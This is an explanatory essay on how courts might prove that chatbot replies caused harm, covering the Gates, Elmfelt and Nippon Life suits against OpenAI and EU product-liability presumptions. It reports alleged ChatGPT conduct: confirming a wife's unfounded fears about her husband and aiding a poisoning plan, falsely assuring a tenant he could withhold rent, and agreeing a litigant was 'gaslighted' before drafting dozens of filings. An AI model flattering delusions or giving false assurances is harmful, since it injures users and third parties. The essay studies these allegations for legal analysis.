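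Unlike random assignment, scheduled ratings cannot remove confounding by things other than the recorded belief. For example, a resident might support the scheme just as much as last week but have new reasons to read about it. Researchers could also ask briefly what people had recently heard about the scheme and from whom. Marta gave ratings only before her first conversation and after her last, so there is no rating from the middle, when her choice of system may have started to follow her opinion.

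## Lawsuits that rest on chat logs

When someone blames a chatbot for an injury, a court has to decide that person's case from whatever records exist and can't wait for a better experiment. Those records rarely include regular measurements of the person's beliefs, but lawyers can often obtain the chat log. Malkin (2026), in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*, notes that parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant chat logs, but that no established rules govern their use in court. Such logs often serve only as circumstantial evidence, so a judge or jury still has to infer the disputed fact from them.

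### What a claimant has to prove

American courts ask two questions about causation. The first is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test).

The conduct at issue is whatever the company allegedly did wrong, which is rarely just offering a chatbot. Suppose Marta signs a contract for a flat in a new scheme after the assistant wrongly tells her that the council has approved it. The council rejects the scheme, and she loses her deposit. If she would have signed even after a correct answer, the false statement made no difference to her decision, although she might never have thought of buying without the assistant.

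California, where claimants filed two of the three suits discussed below, uses the "substantial factor" test. The state's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instructions normally add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so in most cases the test includes the but-for test. Judges omit that sentence when two causes worked independently and each would have been enough, the problem that the NESS test also addresses. If Marta's assistant and search tool had both told her that the council had approved the scheme, neither company could avoid liability on the ground that the other's product had told her the same thing.

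Causes can also work together. Marta might have signed only because her landlord had just raised the rent and she believed the false statement. The statement is still a cause in law, since she would not have signed without it.

The second question is whether the company should be held responsible for what a person then chose to do. A later choice can break the legal chain, as a superseding cause, if it was so unusual that the defendant had no reason to expect it. A serious crime by the user is more likely to count than a tenant following advice about rent. When the user is also the claimant, an unreasonable choice may reduce the compensation instead. Because these rules are about responsibility, a choice that breaks the legal chain may still have depended on what the chatbot wrote.

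California also bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a suit in which the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose rely on this law. The law removes only that defence, so a company can still dispute that its system's output caused the harm.

Civil claimants must show that their claims are more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. For the but-for test, this requires a probability of necessity above 0.5, the same threshold that the doubled-risk rule uses. If the lower bound from studies of other people is below 0.5, the claimant needs evidence about the individual, which often comes mainly from the chat log.

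### Gates v. OpenAI: fears she brought or fears it gave her

James Gates, from North Carolina, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in early November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his wife, Cheryl, to poison him in the summer of 2025 and helped her plan it. According to his complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* (2026), ChatGPT affirmed "her worst unfounded fears" and "invented new reasons for her to fear her husband".

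OpenAI replied that safety is a top priority, that it had banned the user, and that it had given information to law enforcement. The reply does not address causation. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026) reports that in other suits, OpenAI and other companies have argued that chatbot output is free speech, that product liability law does not cover it, and that chatbots are not directly responsible for their users' crimes.

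No court has found that Cheryl Gates poisoned anyone. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 and dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. A civil claim needs less proof than a criminal conviction, but James Gates must show both that she poisoned him and that she would not have done so without ChatGPT's wrongful replies. Suppose jurors think there is a 0.7 probability that the first is true, and a 0.7 probability that the second is true if the first is. The probability that both are true is then 0.49, so his account as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true. Jurors who consider each element separately would still find both proved. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed this problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

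James Gates alleges that his wife, Cheryl, came to believe he was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing. An investigator could find where each fear first appears in the log. If Cheryl wrote that he was tracking her phone before ChatGPT mentioned surveillance, she brought that fear to the conversation. If she wrote only that he had become distant, and the reply suggested that he might be watching her, the chatbot introduced it. She could have had the thought before it appeared in the log, so the first appearance is good evidence but not conclusive.

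Showing that she brought the fears to the chat would not clear OpenAI. A fear that would otherwise have faded or stayed a private worry may have led to a crime only because ChatGPT kept confirming it. Conversely, ChatGPT could have given her a new fear that did not affect what she did. The but-for test depends on whether she would have acted on her fears if ChatGPT had questioned them.

The main rival explanation is trouble in the marriage. The couple had been discussing divorce, according to Hindustan Times, and DV's *Höfðar mál gegn OpenAI* (2026) reports that their difficulties seem to have come from financial strain. Either could have produced both the fears and the long conversations about them, as could an illness that began independently. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects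 the companies' first defence to be that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of the illness, not its cause. He compares the problem to the long debate about whether cannabis causes psychosis.

Chat messages can have contributed to an event only if they came before it. James Gates became violently ill on 10 July 2025, while his wife's conversations with ChatGPT ran from about April to at least September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him* (2026). Messages after 10 July may be evidence of what she had been thinking, but they cannot have caused the illness, so counting all her conversations would overstate her relevant exposure.

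The suit also alleges that ChatGPT supplied practical details, which is a separate causal claim because someone who already wants to commit a crime may still lack the means. Cheryl Gates asked about a toxic plant and said that her husband might try to use it on her, and a screenshot shows ChatGPT replying to one question that she was "asking it for exactly the right reason". She may have been sincere and formed a plan later, or she may have invented the explanation to get an answer, in which case she had the intention before ChatGPT replied. The court would also need to know whether she could easily have found each detail with an ordinary search, which readily turns up general facts about a poisonous plant but not advice tailored to one person.

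Several kinds of evidence could separate these accounts:

- Messages to friends, a doctor or a divorce lawyer from before April 2025 would show whether she already had the same fears.
- Dated shopping records would show whether preparations began before or after the relevant replies. DV reports an allegation that she had searched for syringes on Amazon.
- OpenAI's own copies might fill gaps in the log. James Gates says he found a note in her handwriting that included the words "Clear all convos".
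- A replay of her first messages about the marriage, on the same version of GPT-4o, would show whether the model tended to suggest spying to someone who had not mentioned it.

Her testimony could help establish dates, but people are unreliable about why they changed their minds, and she has strong reasons to blame the chatbot or say nothing. Unusually, the person whose beliefs are in dispute is not the one suing.

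### Elmfelt v. OpenAI: a specific claim and a specific act

Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Dane, also sued in San Francisco in November 2026. Proto Thema's *ChatGPT* (2026) sets out his allegations. The company that managed his home wanted him to give up one of his two dogs, and he thought it owed him money. He says ChatGPT told him that Danish law let him withhold rent and that eviction was legally impossible, then drafted the letter saying he would stop paying. He paid nothing for three months, and the company evicted him in June 2026, leaving him homeless. OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment when the report appeared.

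These allegations are easier to test than a claim that a chatbot gradually changed someone's view of a spouse. The alleged assurance is a statement about the law, which a court can check, and Elmfelt took the specific action it recommended. If the letter he sent matches ChatGPT's draft, then ChatGPT's output reached the landlord, but he may have already decided to stop paying and only wanted help with the wording.

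The most informative entries are therefore the ones just before the first assurance. "Can I withhold rent while they owe me money?" suggests that he was still deciding, while "I'm not paying them another krone, write to them" suggests that he had already decided. His messages after any warning from the landlord also matter. His case would be stronger if he took the warning seriously, asked ChatGPT about it and kept withholding rent only after a new assurance. Sada El-Balad's *استشارة قانونية خاطئة من ChatGPT* reports that his complaint refers to worries about eviction and repeated attempts to check what was real, so the log may contain several such moments.

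Elmfelt exchanged more than 41,000 messages with ChatGPT over about eight months, roughly 170 a day. If ChatGPT repeated the same assurance in many of them, the right comparison is with a chatbot that never gave it.

One rival explanation is that he could not afford the rent. Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* reports his lawyers' statement that he had never been financially secure despite many casual jobs. The lawyers offer this to explain why imagined riches appealed to him, but OpenAI could use it to argue that he would have missed the payments anyway. If his bank records show that he had enough money each month and put the unpaid rent aside, lack of money is an unlikely explanation. Anger at the landlord could also have led him to stop paying.

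Elmfelt must also prove a second counterfactual, that he would have kept his home if he had paid his rent. The company already wanted one of the dogs gone and might have ended the tenancy over that dispute. The eviction papers should list the legal grounds. If unpaid rent is the only one, and the company had taken no steps to evict him before he stopped paying, the link between the missed payments and the eviction is strong.

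He also alleges that ChatGPT convinced him they were business partners developing AI applications worth billions. This belief could have contributed to the same act, since someone who expects to be rich soon may care less about losing a rented flat. If both beliefs came from ChatGPT, the second doesn't help OpenAI's defense, but it affects which fault the court should blame, because correcting the legal advice alone might not have changed his decision if he was counting on the money.

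He used both GPT-4o and GPT-5, which allows another comparison. If one version assured him that he was safe and the other warned him, his actions under each could show how much he relied on the answers. The overdose suit alleges that ChatGPT similarly changed its behavior, first refusing to advise the man about drugs and then doing so after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. A model change that the user did not choose is closer to an experiment than a user's choice between two apps. But other things change over the same months, and a researcher cannot average out their effects with only one user.

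An investigator should also check the dates. Sada El-Balad reports that the problem began in March 2025, about 15 months before the eviction. Eight months of messages cannot cover that whole period, so the investigator should look for other advice Elmfelt received when he wasn't using ChatGPT.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI: a second opinion that agreed with her

The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in an Illinois federal court in March 2026 over the actions of a ChatGPT user, Graciela Dela Torre. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) describes the allegations. Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed a release giving up future claims. A year later she was dissatisfied and contacted her attorney, who told her there had been no errors and the release prevented her from reopening the case. She uploaded the correspondence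 to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT allegedly agreed that she was. She dismissed her attorneys and filed a motion drafted by ChatGPT to reopen the case. The court denied it, but she added Nippon Life to another lawsuit. The insurer says ChatGPT helped with at least 44 filings, and it wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

Nippon Life's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "intentionally induced and facilitated" a breach of the settlement. But another passage, quoted in JetStream's *AI Advisory*, describes replies that "encouraged and reinforced Dela Torre's desire to challenge the agreement". That wording implies that she already had the desire. We can judge the replies' influence more clearly by considering each step she took separately.

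| Step | What the allegations show | Would she have taken it without ChatGPT's agreement and drafting? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to reopen the case | She asked her attorney about it first | Yes |
| Dismissing her attorneys | She did so after ChatGPT criticized their letters | Uncertain |
| Filing the first motion | ChatGPT drafted it | Uncertain |
| Making dozens of other filings | ChatGPT drafted them | Probably fewer of them |

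The attorney's advice can support either side. OpenAI could argue that Dela Torre rejected accurate information from a qualified person, so she was determined to go on whatever anyone told her. Nippon Life could answer that she didn't act while her attorney was her only adviser, but did once ChatGPT agreed with her. OpenAI's explanation becomes more likely if she threatened to dismiss her attorneys before she consulted ChatGPT, and Nippon Life's if she wrote to someone that she was ready to let the matter go, then changed course the day after ChatGPT's answer.

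Her question also invited agreement. A company could test its effect by replaying it alongside a neutral version, such as "Does a signed release prevent someone from reopening a settled case?" If the model answered the neutral version correctly but agreed with her when she asked about gaslighting, her suspicion probably prompted the agreement. That agreement could still be a design fault, and it could have changed what she did next.

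Other evidence should include any approach Dela Torre made to a second lawyer, drafts she wrote herself, and documents from her earlier dealings with courts. Nippon Life did not sue her, but either side could question her as a witness. Some people represent themselves without AI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in just over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. She could therefore plausibly have filed the first motion unaided, but the studies are little help in judging whether she would have produced 44 documents.

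The court may not need a yes-or-no answer about the costs. If each of the 44 filings cost Nippon Life the same amount, about $6,800, and Dela Torre would have made 10 without ChatGPT, the other 34 would account for about $232,000 of the $300,000. The number 10 is invented, but the example shows how a chatbot could be responsible for most of the damage without having made her want to sue.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts sequences of words (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026), and that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent the claims require. Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, that the way OpenAI trained the model shows the intent, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Kalish reports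 that the case was still pending on 9 October 2026. If OpenAI wins on knowledge and intent, the court will not have to decide whether ChatGPT changed anything Dela Torre did.

### What judges have decided so far

Early rulings in chatbot injury cases mostly deal with questions that come before causation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge rejected at an early stage the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The ruling, described by Frances and colleagues, allowed the case to continue but did not establish why the boy died.

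Parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025 after their son's suicide, claiming wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused the death and relied on the same chat history, including passages about difficulties that had begun earlier.

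Claimants know they will face this defence. The parents of Mathias Habib, who sued in October 2026 after their son's suicide, say he had no history of mental health problems. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the parents, police also found no illness or family conflict. Ruling out those causes makes the chatbot a more likely explanation, but there may be other causes that nobody recorded.

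The most relevant ruling on causation is procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates sued OpenAI in separate courts, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI wanted the federal suit dismissed because of the parallel one in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes his reasoning that whether the model caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's. This reasoning is sound, because the same replies might have been necessary for one death and made no difference to the other. Seeborg did not decide whether the chatbot had caused either death.

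A court can also act on a future risk without deciding what caused a past harm. In another case, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked for about three weeks, until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

Juries have begun to decide comparable questions about social media. In a Los Angeles case that Frances and colleagues describe, jurors awarded $6 million to someone who said Instagram and YouTube were negligently designed to be addictive. Negligence requires causation, so the jurors must have accepted that the companies' conduct contributed to the harm.

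### European rules that presume a cause

The European Union has changed what some claimants must prove. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive helps them in three ways:

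1. Someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
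3. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption with its own evidence. The directive's introductory text lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty. It gives no numerical threshold for "likely". The change could matter most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, not just that it is more likely than not.

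None of this helps the three claimants above, who sued in America over products already on the market. In similar European cases, a person poisoned by a spouse would have a physical injury, which the directive covers. An insurer could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. A tenant could claim for medically recognized psychological harm or destroyed belongings, but not for purely financial losses. The directive's introductory text also excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so courts will have to decide whether a bad answer is information or faulty software. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the law professor Robin Feldman raises the similar question, for American cases, of whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers.

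Disclosure could produce some of the missing evidence, such as stored memories, system prompts, model versions and the company's own tests. Records of the model version might determine which law applies, since a substantial modification can count as a new product. But disclosure cannot show what a user would have believed if the replies had been different.

The presumptions can shift the burden of that gap from the claimant to the company. In a European version of the Gates case, with a chatbot released in 2027, a court might find the chatbot defective because it confirms users' delusions. If the court also decided that violence against a spouse is typically consistent with that defect, it would presume the causal link, and the company would have to show that the violence would probably have happened anyway. Messages from before the first conversation with the chatbot might be enough, but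 without them the company would struggle to show this. The court would also need evidence about groups of users to decide what is typical, and there is very little for rare harms.

Suppose 100 people bring claims with the same evidence. The defect was necessary for the harm in 30 of them, but nobody can tell which, so each claim has a probability of necessity of 0.3. Under the ordinary American standard, all 100 people lose, including the 30 who should have won. If a presumption applies and the company cannot rebut it, they all win, including the 70 whose harm would have happened anyway. The second result may be preferable, since the company designed the product and can spread the cost over its users. But the defect harmed only 30 people under either rule, so a researcher who counted the 100 judgments against the company as confirmed cases of chatbot influence would overcount by 70.
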